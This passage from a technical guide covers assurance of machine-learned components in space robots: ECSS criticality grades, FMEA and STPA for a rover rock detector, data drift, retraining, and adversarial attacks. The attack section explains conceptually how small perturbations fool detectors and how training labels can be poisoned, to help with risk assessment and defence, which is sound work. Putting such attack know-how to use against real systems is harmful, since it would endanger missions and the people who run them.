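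In *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025) also report that neither NASA's nor ECSS's software standards account for machine learning. They want to use a learned model to detect faults in data from space robots built by MDA Space.

The handbook applies the usual ECSS criticality categories, A to D, to learned components. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether the system has a compensating provision, which is hardware, software or a procedure that prevents the failure from having its full effect. The last column of the table shows the category that software must meet when it acts as such a provision.

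| Severity | Example | Category without a provision | Category with a provision | Category of a software provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of life | A | B | A |
| Critical | Loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major | Major mission degradation | C | D | C |
| Minor or negligible | Minor mission degradation | D | Not specified | Not specified |

The ECSS handbook excludes category A software, so it offers no guidance for a learned component whose failure could kill someone when no other safeguard is in place.

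Suppose a rover relies entirely on its learned rock detector to avoid boulders, and one missed boulder could end the mission. Loss of the mission is a critical consequence, so the detector is category B. The team then adds a stereo check, which measures the height of the ground ahead with two cameras and stops the rover if anything is taller than 25 centimetres. With this check in place, the detector drops to category C.

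But the stereo check is also software, and it must meet category B. The team still has to do the strict work, though now on a short geometric routine that engineers know how to verify. A bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels would also lower the detector to category C, as would a rule that operators approve each stretch of driving. On Mars, each approval would add an average of about 25 minutes of signal time.

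ECSS advises against using a second learned component as the provision, since both could make the same mistake. A conventional check can also share a weakness with the detector, for example if both depend on a camera with a dusty lens. For category B applications, ECSS suggests limiting the power supplies, memory and data interfaces that the learned component shares with the checks around it, which ECSS calls the safety cage.

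The severity level can be debatable. ECSS lists "loss of mission" as critical for dependability but "loss of system" as catastrophic for safety, and a wrecked rover could arguably be either. If the team classed it as catastrophic, an unprotected detector would be category A and outside the handbook's scope, so the team needs to decide the severity level before it designs the software.

The same team's stereo check counts for less under the military standard. A planetary rover almost certainly costs more than $10 million, so its loss is classed as catastrophic. The check moves the detector from control category 1 to 2, but the criticality index stays at 1. To reach index 2, the team would need several independent safeguards and a second party to complete each command.

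A grade can also become outdated when people find new uses for a component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues from case studies of driver assistance that flaws in learned perception can have critical effects even in components with the lowest safety grade. On a rover, a terrain classifier might start in category D because only scientists use its labels. If operators later use those labels to plan drives, the team has to regrade it.

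### Filling in an FMEA for a rock detector

For a system with a learned component, ECSS recommends at least an FMEA. The team goes through each module's failure modes and works out the local and system-wide effects of each. It can do this before anyone has chosen a network, because the analysis deals with the component's function and interfaces. An extended version, FMECA, also ranks the failure modes by combining severity with probability.

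The handbook divides failure modes into two groups. A component can fail to perform its function, perform it wrongly or perform it at the wrong time. Its inputs or outputs can also be wrong in amount, value, range or type. The FMEA below applies these failure modes to a hypothetical detector that turns camera images into a rock map for a route planner.

| Failure mode | Example | Local effect | Effect on the rover | Severity | Possible provision |
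|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | The detector crashes | The planner keeps using the last map | It drives past the mapped ground and hits a boulder | Critical | Stop at the edge of the map |
| Function performed wrongly | A boulder in shadow gets the label "flat" | The planner routes the rover over it | A broken wheel ends the mission | Critical | Stereo height check |
| Function performed wrongly | A shadow gets the label "rock" | The planner chooses a detour | It loses an hour | Minor | None |
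| Wrong timing | The map arrives three seconds late | The planner assumes an old position | It turns too late and hits a boulder | Critical | Reject old maps |
| Amount of input | Half of the image is missing | The map shows no rocks on that side | It turns into a boulder | Critical | Reject incomplete images |
| Value of input | The recorded camera angle is two degrees off | Rocks appear at the wrong distance | It scrapes a wheel and must drive more slowly | Major | Check the angle against a known part of the rover |
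| Range of output | A rock's height comes out as −0.4 metres | The planner treats the rock as a shallow dip | It drives into the rock | Critical | Reject impossible heights |
| Type of input | The camera sends 16-bit numbers to a network that expects 8-bit ones | The network labels a scrambled image | It follows a meaningless map into a boulder | Critical | Test the interface before launch |

ECSS calls for the team to consider mitigation for every failure of critical severity or worse, which covers six of these eight rows. Most of the provisions are simple. A program can check that a map is recent or an image is complete without information about how the network works. The shadowed boulder is harder to deal with because the rover needs another way to measure the ground.

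The two opposite errors under "performed wrongly" also need separate rows. A missed boulder can end the mission, while a false alarm delays it by an hour. The handbook gives a similar example of a lunar lander, which may crash if it fires its engines late but may only waste fuel if it fires them early. Radiation damage to the network's weights could cause either error, and ECSS suggests deliberately flipping bits to test for it.

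### A detector that works as built and misjudges the ground

Suppose the rock detector has passed all its tests, including one that required it to find 95 percent of rocks. On the Moon, it receives a clear, complete image on time and runs without a software fault, but it labels a boulder in a long shadow as flat ground. It would make the same error every time it received that image.

The FMEA lists this event under "performed wrongly" and gives its effect and severity. But that one row might cover thousands of different scenes that will fool the detector, and it does not help the team identify them. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) consider established safety methods a poor match for machine learning, partly because of missed and false detections like these.

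A second case is harder to find with an FMEA. This time the detector labels the dark area "unknown", as its specification requires. The planner's specification only requires it to avoid anything labelled "rock", so it drives across the unknown area and hits the boulder. Both components met their specifications, so an engineer who examines them separately may find no failure to record.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software cut the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The engineers had also decided to start that part of the software early to even out the load on the processor.

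In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the crash to show that a system can fail even when none of its components does. They argue that FMEA misses such accidents because it assumes both that components behave the same alone as together and that engineers can ignore feedback loops and other indirect interactions.

### Asking when a command is unsafe

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on the commands in a system rather than its component failures. The team first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Next, it draws the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command and what feedback they receive. It then looks for unsafe control actions, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines as actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Finally, the team works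 out why each unsafe action might occur.

The team looks for unsafe control actions by asking four questions about every command, illustrated here with a route planner's command to drive forward two metres.

| Question | Example of an unsafe case |
|---|---|
| When is it unsafe not to give the command? | The rover is in a hollow that will soon be too dark to recharge its battery |
| When is it unsafe to give it? | The next two metres include ground labelled "unknown" |
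| When is it unsafe to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The rover has turned, but the new rock map has not arrived |
| When is it unsafe to stop too soon or continue too long? | The rover stops halfway across soft sand and sinks |

The second row contains the accident that the FMEA could miss. To explain it, the team examines the planner's process model, which is the information about the rover and its surroundings that the planner uses to choose a command. Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when such a model is wrong. Here the planner's model has only two kinds of ground, rock and clear, so unknown ground counts as clear. The team can now add a requirement that the planner treat unknown ground as an obstacle until the stereo check shows that it is flat.

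A process model can also be wrong because feedback is missing, incorrect or late, and *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes these among the causes to look for. The failed Astrobee docking would be an example if the team is right that the robot had a bad position estimate.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They also report that it took less time and money. But both helped develop STPA, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. A longer list of scenarios is also not always better, since engineers have to read all of it and decide what to fix.

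STPA does not produce a likelihood either. Under STPA, a control action is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a worst-case environment, however rare. The team can therefore give the result a consequence rank in its risk register, but still has to get a likelihood rank from another source.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because it can turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no intermediate steps for an engineer to examine. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases and tests the controller in each one. The paper applies this method to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 25 centimetres from obstacles. The phases are takeoff and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

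In each phase, Senczyszyn and colleagues look for commands that are too strong or too weak, too early or too late, missing, or right in general but wrong for the situation. They also vary the conditions step by step, for example by hiding up to half of the sensors' field of view, delaying readings by up to five frames, or adding wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The results help them estimate how likely each accident scenario is, set limits on where the drone may fly, and decide what to change in its training. They acknowledge that this cannot guarantee safety, and people still have to interpret the results.

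Training can introduce hazards. In the handbook, ECSS assumes that teams need not consider safety during the training phase and treats the finished model as the smallest unit of software. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that most researchers who apply STPA to learned components also look only at what happens after deployment, and it proposes a version called DeepSTPA that includes the development process. Under DeepSTPA, accepting a set of training images for the rock detector would count as a control action. That action would be unsafe if the rover is going to the Moon's south pole, where the Sun stays close to the horizon, and none of the images show long shadows.

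## Drift between training data and the mission environment

If the rock detector's team adds the missing images of long shadows to the training set, the detector may suit the landing site when the rover arrives. But dust, the seasons and the rover's travels will keep changing the camera's images. ECSS expects learned software to cope with new situations only within its training domain, so the team needs a way to tell when the rover has left that domain.

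### How the data can change

The inputs often change, as when dust settles on the lens, the Sun drops toward the horizon, or the rover moves from bedrock onto gravel. A rock should still be classified as a rock, but its image no longer resembles the ones in the training set. How often each kind of object appears can also change, even when the individual images look familiar, as when a rover enters a field where boulders are ten times as common.

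In other cases, the terrain looks the same in images but behaves differently. A rover may cross sand safely for months and then reach sand that looks identical but is softer. The classifier still labels it "safe", so the rover drives onto it and its wheels sink.

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving data to test how well a neural network could predict wheel slip from images. A slip of 0.3 means that the rover moves 0.7 metres when its wheels turn far enough for one metre. On days held back from training, the network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured slip, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Without a training step that linked the images to readings such as tilt and suspension angle, the correlation fell to 0.32.

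Chiu and colleagues conclude that appearance alone does not determine slip. The drop is weak support, because both versions of the network predict from images alone and differ only in training. The full version's 0.72 is better support, because even that version left much of the slip unexplained.

Simulated training data differs from the mission environment from the start. This isn't strictly drift, because nothing has changed over time, but it causes the same errors, and more tests in the same simulator won't reveal it.

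### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. To detect such inputs, engineers reduce each image to a few numbers called features, such as its brightness and contrast or values from inside the network. They then measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

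1. Compute the features of every training image.
2. Calculate the mean of each feature (together written μ) and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how strongly they vary together.
3. For a new image with features x, compute the squared distance D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
4. Raise an alarm if D² exceeds a threshold.

If the features are independent, the formula simplifies to dividing each feature's distance from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. For example, if an image's brightness is 3 standard deviations from its mean and its contrast is 2, the squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13. If both features follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of familiar images score below 9.21, so this image triggers an alarm. About one familiar image in 665 would score 13 or more.

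The covariance matrix matters when features are correlated. Suppose bright images usually have high contrast, with a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 3 standard deviations above the mean in brightness and 2 above in contrast now scores only 9.4, because it follows the usual pattern. If its contrast is 2 below the mean instead, it scores 63.

The 9.21 threshold applies only to two normally distributed features. Real features are seldom normally distributed, and a network may produce hundreds of them. A team can instead run the detector on familiar images held out of training and set the threshold so that 1 percent of their scores exceed it.

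No threshold on image novelty will detect the softer sand, because it looks like the sand in the training images. The rover would have to compare predicted and measured slip, which it can do only once its wheels are on the sand.

### What false alarms cost

A detector that checks one image per second processes 28,800 images during an eight-hour drive. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, it would raise 288 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. If a Mars rover stopped each time to consult operators on Earth, signal travel alone would take about 120 hours.

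The team could raise the threshold. In the example with two features, a threshold of 20.5 would reduce expected false alarms to one per drive, but the image that scored 13 would pass unnoticed. The team could also require several alarms in a row, though consecutive images show much the same ground, so one odd but harmless rock could trigger them all. Switching to a simpler fallback controller would lose less time per alarm than stopping.

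Counting alarms over a longer period is more useful for detecting slow drift. An hour of familiar images should produce about 36 alarms. A count of 100 suggests that conditions have changed, even if no single image justified a stop.

A detector can also perform worse on a rover than it does by itself. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a study for the European Space Agency, simulated a rover with a novelty detector for finding objects of scientific interest. The detector was a small network trained to reconstruct images of ordinary terrain, and it flagged anything it reconstructed badly. The specification for the network alone was an 80 percent detection rate. In 108 runs with different routes, times of day and targets, the rover found 60 targets, or 56 percent.

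The test produced five false alarms in 132 images, a rate of 3.8 percent against the 16 percent allowed. ESA warned that the test terrain was very small. Even at the measured rate, the eight-hour drive would produce about 1,090 false alarms.

### Classifiers on later images from Mars

Since late 2016, NASA has used neural networks on Earth to label images from Mars so that people can search the agency's archive. Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Mars Image Content Classification*, reported on the first years of use and on an updated network for images from the Curiosity rover. They split the Curiosity images by date, which makes it possible to look for drift.

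| Sols | Use | Original images | Accuracy | Accuracy of confident labels | Images without a confident label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–948 | Training | 2,000 | 99.6% | 100% | 18.8% |
| 949–1920 | Validation | 300 | 78.3% | 96.5% | 52.7% |
| 1921–2224 | Test | 600 | 74.5% | 90.3% | 51.8% |

The drop from 99.6 to 78.3 percent could come from drift, overfitting or both, because the first figure was measured on the training images. Separating the two effects would require images from the first 948 sols that were not used in training. Both figures in the later drop, from 78.3 to 74.5 percent, come from images not used in training, but the samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

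The archive shows users only labels with at least 90 percent confidence. The last two columns give the results for these labels after the team adjusted the network's confidence to match its accuracy on the validation images. Their error rate rose from 3.5 to 9.7 percent in the later period, which is harder to attribute to chance, though some of the rise may still come from tuning on the earlier images. The network also gave no confident label to about half of the later images. This is acceptable in a search engine, but a rover can't ignore half of its images of the ground ahead.

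Wagstaff and colleagues suspect that the mix of subjects changed as Curiosity drove to new places. A second network, for images taken from orbit, was 92.8 percent accurate on its test set but confidently recognised only about 2 percent of the 42 "spiders", which are pits with radiating troughs near the south pole. The spiders in the test set looked so unlike those in the validation set that even people had trouble seeing them as the same thing. Vasu, Lu and colleagues have since built a replacement for the Curiosity network that shows users the evidence behind each label (*Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024).

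In *MANTLE*, Durai and Doran (2026) separate memorisation from drift more cleanly. Their network outlines boulders in Curiosity's images. The training and validation images came from different days in the same period, sols 17 to 2302, and a further 53 test images came from sol 2305 onward. The overlap between predicted and true boulders was 75.3 percent of their combined area on the validation images and 73.5 percent on the later ones, a drop of only 1.8 percentage points.

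This result is encouraging, but the test used only 53 images, all of which had passed the same filters as the training images. The filters removed low-quality images and images without boulders. The test may therefore have excluded images taken through a badly dusted lens, and it could not show whether the network falsely detects boulders in images that contain none.

*OWLS* (2026) describes a test of a general-purpose vision model, without further training, on images from Perseverance and India's lunar rover Pragyan. The model mostly separated ground from hazards but made mistakes under extreme lighting. The researchers judged the results by eye because labelled images from real missions were too scarce to calculate a score.

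### From simulation to reality

A spacecraft approaching a satellite to repair it must estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) tests a way to tell when such an estimate can be trusted. The method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible poses instead of a single one. Engineers run the pose-estimation network on labelled images, record its errors, and make the sets just wide enough to contain the true pose in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent. The sets are guaranteed to achieve that share on new images only if those images resemble the labelled ones.

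Chenni and colleagues set the width with synthetic images and then tested the method on 9,531 photographs of a satellite mockup in a laboratory. The sets were meant to contain the true pose 90 percent of the time, but they did so for only 80.4 percent of the images in diffuse light and 66.0 percent of those under a direct lamp. Some failures were obvious because no pose fitted and the set was empty. But for 8.0 percent of the images in diffuse light and 18.1 percent of those under the lamp, the set looked normal and excluded the true pose, so the spacecraft would have had no warning.

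The 95 percent sets contained the true pose almost 97 percent of the time under both kinds of light, so a team that checked only those sets would have missed the problem.

The remedy was to restyle the synthetic images to look like the laboratory photographs and recalibrate the width of the prediction sets. The 90 percent sets then contained the true pose about 93 percent of the time, and silent failures fell to about 3 percent. However, the sets became much wider and the best single estimate became less accurate. The restyling network had also trained on the unlabeled test photographs, and a real mission may have few such pictures before the spacecraft arrives.

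Two years earlier, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2024) reported in *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* that heavily varied training images had effectively closed the gap on the same dataset. The two results are compatible. Chenni and colleagues note that even the best networks still fail on some real images, and the average accuracy that Legrand and colleagues measured can hide such failures.

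Varying the training conditions also helps with motion control. In *Sim2Dust*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained controllers in simulation and ran them on a small rover driving over basalt gravel. A controller trained on one fixed terrain followed a target moving at 15 centimetres per second with an average error of 4.2 centimetres. When the team varied the terrain, physics, sensor noise and delays during training, the error fell to 3.3 centimetres.

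The next controller also used a depth camera, and its error was 9.2 centimetres. The paper attributes this to noise and gaps in the camera data, which the real gravel caused and the simulation did not include. Making the simulation more realistic did not always help. Another 82 hours of training with simulated grains of soil slightly improved the controller without a camera at low speed, but raised its error from 3.6 to 4.3 centimetres at 25 centimetres per second. All these runs used an external motion-capture system to locate the rover, and no such system would be available on the Moon.

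### Training a network in orbit

Lupu and colleagues first trained their Moon-tracking network aboard their small satellite in August 2025. The satellite's thermal camera had photographed the Moon, and the team on Earth had chosen 40 of the pictures, marked the Moon in each and sent the labels back. The labels took up 172 kilobytes, whereas new network weights would have taken up 6.5 megabytes. The satellite started from weights prepared before launch and trained on the images for 60 passes, which took about 13 minutes.

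The network's average overlap score exceeded 0.9 out of 1. But the team set aside only eight images, a fifth of the total, for testing, so the score is weak evidence of how well the network handles unusual views of the Moon.

The network marked the Moon in each new frame, a filter smoothed its estimated position, and the attitude controller turned the satellite to centre the Moon. On 6 January 2026 the satellite swung back and forth with an average error of 200 pixels, but on 26 January the average error was 7 pixels.

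Both runs used the same network weights, from another round of training in December. Between the runs, the team fixed a camera buffer that supplied old frames, doubled the frame rate, and corrected a setting that made the satellite turn twice as far as it should. Someone who looked only at the poor pointing might have blamed drift and retrained the network unnecessarily.

### Freezing, retraining or learning on board

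A mission can keep the weights it launched with, retrain the model on Earth, or let the robot update the model itself.

| Policy | Response to drift | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Operators restrict where and when the robot uses the model | The model fits its surroundings less and less, and its test results go out of date |
| Retraining on the ground | Engineers label new data, retrain, test and send an update | The update arrives late, or performs worse in the old conditions |
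| Learning on board | The robot changes its own weights | The robot acts on weights that no engineer has tested |

Freezing has one real advantage, which is that the version engineers tested is the version that runs. It suits short missions in familiar conditions.

Retraining on the ground lets engineers test each update, but they have to send it over a slow link. Durai and Doran propose leaving most of the network, about 85 megabytes, permanently on the rover and replacing only a small final part for each task. Their two final parts take up 0.4 and 2.9 megabytes. They have not yet tried the scheme from start to finish or on flight-like hardware. Replacing the final part also cannot restore detail that the permanent part discards.

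A shortage of labels is another problem. A rover can produce some itself by measuring how much it slips on each metre it drives. But it avoids ground that looks dangerous, so it collects the fewest labels where errors would do the most harm. Chiu and colleagues found that large slip values were rare in Perseverance's data for this sort of reason.

Learning on board avoids the wait for an update, though Lupu and colleagues still needed people to supply the labels. It also puts a new load on the hardware. In ground tests, training caused brief surges of current that cut the computer's power after about 30 seconds. An earlier stress test had not revealed the problem because it drew more power on average but caused no surges.

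Kaczmarek (2026), in *Self-Organizing Resilience for Long-Term Threat Adaptation in Neuromorphic Space Systems*, suggests limits for such learning and tests them in a simulated space station. The learned component monitors telemetry for attacks and does not steer anything. Each proposed change first runs alongside the working version. The system adopts the change only if detection improves enough while false alarms, computing time and energy use stay within limits. Otherwise, it restores the old version. It logs every outcome.

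The system rejected 23 percent of the changes, so the checks had an effect. But the results are preliminary and cover one kind of attack. The paper reports no missed deadlines, which is hard to reconcile with its average computing time of 2.1 milliseconds and time limit of 1.5 milliseconds. Kaczmarek acknowledges that an attacker could still feed the system poisoned data.

Retraining on the ground seems a better default than learning on board for a rock detector whose mistakes could end the mission. Dust usually builds up slowly enough to leave time for an update. Before sending an update, the team should test it on recent images and on a fixed set of old ones, scoring large rocks separately. The rover should keep the previous weights in case the new ones perform worse. Learning on board makes more sense when conditions change faster than the team on Earth can respond, or when a mistake would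 only lose an image.

### Putting dates on a drift risk

Every likelihood needs a time period, and the choice of period matters more for drift because the risk can rise from month to month. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of dust causing a damaging miss is 0.1 percent in the first month and doubles every month, the total chance is about 0.7 percent over three months and 6.2 percent over six. On the scale of the invented lunar register, the likelihood is 3 over three months and 4 over six. With a consequence of 4, the same risk is medium over three months and high over six.

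A team that measured the first month and assumed a constant rate would expect only 0.6 percent over six months, about a tenth of the true figure. The risk entry therefore needs a review date as well as a period. The cumulative risk passes 1 percent, the boundary between the two ranks, during the fourth month, so the team should review the entry by the end of the third month. Goddard's six-monthly review of accepted risks would come too late, since almost nine-tenths of the risk falls in months four to six.

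Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date, such as a move to new terrain, a change of season, a software update or a sustained rise in out-of-distribution alarms. Test results also need dates, because conditions change. The Curiosity network's 74.5 percent accuracy applies to sols 1921 to 2224, and a team that quoted it for a later part of the mission would assume that nothing had changed since.

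## Adversarial inputs and tampered training data

An attacker looks for the inputs or training images that will do the most damage, so checks that catch natural problems, such as a dusty lens or a change of season, may miss an attack. In *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, a 2023 survey since revised to cover incidents up to 2026, Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues say they know of no satellite failure or break-in publicly confirmed to have been caused by adversarial machine learning. The evidence on how these attacks would work therefore comes from simulations and laboratory tests.

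### Stage, access and goal

Security engineers classify attacks on learned components by the stage they target, the access they require and the attacker's goal. In *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, Weber and Franke (2024) divide the life of a learned component into development, training and operation. An integrity attack makes the component's output wrong, an availability attack makes the component slow or unusable, and a privacy attack reveals its training data or inner workings. The rover examples below are invented.

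| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Goal | Example for a rock detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A place in the software supply chain | Integrity | A base model from outside contains a hidden flaw |
| Training | An account on the team's image store | Integrity | Boulders in long shadows get the label "flat" |
| Training | The same | Availability | So many labels are wrong that the team cannot use the detector |
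| Operation | The ground network or the scene itself | Integrity | An altered map shows a boulder field as smooth |
| Operation | The same | Availability | An image takes so long to process that the rock map arrives late |
| Operation | Permission to query the detector | Privacy | A rival copies the detector by studying its answers |

An attacker's access also includes what they know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which changes to an input will fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and either relies on the network's outputs or trains a substitute network and tries attacks on that first. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

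Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, collected attacks from the research literature. More than 80 percent of the records concern integrity, and only 4 percent concern availability. These figures reflect what researchers choose to study, and real attackers may have other priorities. Availability also matters for a rover, because a map that arrives late can wreck it just as a wrong map can.

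### Why a small change can alter the output

A very simple rock detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, add the results, and report a rock if the total is above zero. Changing one pixel by 0.01, too little for a person to notice, shifts the total by only 0.0001. But if every pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A clear detection with a total of 0.6 falls to −0.4, and the detector misses the rock.

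Camera noise of the same size has much less effect because its random shifts mostly cancel. They typically add up to √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's total. A detector can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail under attack. The attack also barely changes the image's average brightness and contrast, so a novelty alarm that relies on them would probably not trigger.

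Many real networks respond to small changes roughly as a simple sum would. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) also point to the networks' reliance on fine details such as edges and textures, which small changes can disturb.

### Attacks on a simulated approach to a satellite

In an ESA-funded study, Wang, Aouf and their colleagues at City, University of London and ESA tested such attacks on spacecraft navigation. They simulated a spacecraft that approaches a model of the Jason-1 satellite from 60 metres away and should stop 10 metres from it, give or take one metre. A neural network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from each camera image. Without an attack, its average errors were 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees.

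The attack changes each pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the network's error. To detect it, the team used SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature inside a network contributed to its answer. The navigation network has 1,000 such features and nine outputs, so each image gives 9,000 values. The team trained a second network to use these values to distinguish attacked images from normal ones.

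The next table gives the results by attack strength, measured as a share of the full brightness range. The second column covers attacks on 20 consecutive images, starting at six different distances from the satellite. The laboratory images show a one-ninth-scale mock-up of the satellite.

| Strength | Attacks that made the chaser miss | Detector accuracy, simulated images | Detector accuracy, laboratory images |
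|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 of 6 | 97.7% | 90.4% |
| 5% | 5 of 6 | over 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 2 of 6 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 6 of 6 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy averaged 99.21 percent in simulation and 96.29 percent in the laboratory. These averages overstate its usefulness because they include attacks that change the image by 30 or 50 percent, which anyone looking at it would notice. Weak attacks matter more, and the detector did worst on the weakest. The weakest attack never made the simulated chaser miss, but weak attacks disturbed the position estimates more on laboratory images than in simulation. Attacks of 10 percent also caused fewer misses than attacks of 5 percent, though it is hard to tell whether this difference is real with one reported outcome per combination.

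The accuracy figures count both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, and the paper does not report the two separately. If half of the laboratory images were attacked, an accuracy of 90.4 percent could mean that the detector missed 19 percent of the attacked images, or that it raised false alarms on 19 percent of the normal ones. In the second case, a chaser taking one image per second would get about 690 false alarms an hour with no attacker present.

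ESA's project summary, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), also reports a physical test. The team projected the attack pattern onto the mock-up, and the detection rate fell to 80 percent, probably because lighting and the camera's processing altered the pattern. Even without an attack, the navigation network's average position error on laboratory images was 1.43 metres, more than the one-metre tolerance in the simulated approach.

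The project also covered a simulated Mars landing, in which three controllers trained by reinforcement learning operated in turn as the lander descended. The lander touched down softly in all 300 tests without attacks. When an attack continued until touchdown, the two attack detectors the team compared were 96 and 98 percent accurate. When the attack lasted only 30 time steps, their accuracy fell to 90 and 93 percent. The short attack left the lander in situations absent from training, and the detectors had to distinguish these from further attacks. The team had no real landing images to test with.

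All the digital tests used the attack method on which the detectors had trained, so they give little evidence of how the detectors would handle other methods. An attacker who knew about a detector could also look for changes that fool both it and the navigation network. The detector is a learned component, and ECSS advises against relying on one learned component to protect another. ESA notes that the project did not thoroughly examine what a spacecraft should do after an alarm.

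### How exposure differs between robots

To repeat the projector experiment in orbit, an attacker would have to get close to the target or mark its surface before launch. Such access depends heavily on where a robot works.

| Robot | Likely routes for an attack | Could someone alter the scene? | Signal time, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Ground network, training data, suppliers | Hardly | About 25 minutes on average |
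| Lunar vehicle | The same, perhaps with more companies involved | Only with another vehicle nearby | Under 3 seconds |
| Robot approaching a satellite | The same, plus the satellite's owner and builder | Yes, by marking the satellite or shining light on it | Usually under a second |

A Mars rover is almost impossible to attack physically, but much of the data used to operate it passes through computers on Earth, including the orbital images that Claude models used to plan two drives. The long communication delay would make an attack on those computers worse, since operators might learn of a bad command only after the rover had carried it out.

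Operators can intervene sooner on the Moon if they notice the attack, but several companies may share a lunar mission, and each has staff and computers that an attacker could target. A robot approaching a satellite is probably the most exposed of the three. Its camera points at an object that other people built and may still control, and a wrong position estimate in the last few metres can cause a collision before anyone reacts. Peled and colleagues add that commercial launches have made it easier to put a spacecraft near someone else's.

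The ground segment (the stations, control centres and networks on Earth) is often the most accessible part of a satellite system. In an example assessment for a simple mission in low Earth orbit, the Aerospace Corporation lists attacks through ground systems, insiders, suppliers and the development environment among the threats that most need mitigation. An attacker can also use any of these routes to reach training data, although the assessment names no threat specific to learned components.

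### Why attacks have no stable frequency

The chance of an attack, unlike the chance that dust will settle on a lens, depends on how well the team has prepared for it. If the team closes one route, an attacker may give up or try another, and a successful attack may encourage imitators. Attackers' motives also change with politics and money, and no test of the rover can measure them.

Past incidents give little help in estimating how likely attacks on machine-learned autonomy are. Peled and colleagues collected more than 200 reported attacks on satellites and related services from 1962 to 2026, or roughly three a year, but the number has grown from decade to decade, and the 2020s already have more than any earlier decade. The number of active satellites also rose, from about 4,900 in 2019 to more than 12,000 in 2025. Many of the incidents involved radio jamming, and how often that happens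 is a poor guide to how often somebody will tamper with a rover's training images.

Some attacks may also go unrecognised. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, a report on a meeting of 40 specialists, Falco, Fischer and Slay cite the ambiguity that the harsh environment of space creates. Radiation, drift and an attacker could each cause the same wrong position estimate.

Risk assessors therefore often replace frequency with feasibility, which is how easily a particular attacker could carry out a particular attack. NASA's conditional likelihood for deliberate attacks is similar.

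### How FRAME turns feasibility into a score

The FRAME method starts with a questionnaire about one system and one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The answers give each attack a feasibility F and an impact I between 0 and 1. FRAME takes the attack's success rate S from published experiments on similar systems. It then calculates the likelihood L separately for digital and physical versions of the attack and combines the two:

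L = 1 − (1 − F_digital × S_digital) × (1 − F_physical × S_physical)

The risk score is 10 × L × I, where L is likelihood and I is impact. For example, a hypothetical attack on a rock detector might have a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.8 if digital, and a feasibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.5 if physical. The likelihood is then 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. With an impact of 0.9, the score is about 4.1 out of 10.

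This formula does not include how often anyone attempts the attack. A score of 4.1 can help a team compare two attacks, but the likelihood of 0.46 does not mean that an attack will succeed in 46 percent of missions, so it does not belong in the same column of a risk register as a 3 percent chance of dust damage.

The inputs are also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract success rates from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Researchers probably publish successful attacks more often than failed ones, which would raise the scores. The printed formula for impact gives a lower value for more serious harm, contrary to the accompanying text, so a team should correct it before use.

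Security experts rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across six real systems. However, they saw its rankings before giving their ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent ranking would be.

### A satellite version of FRAME

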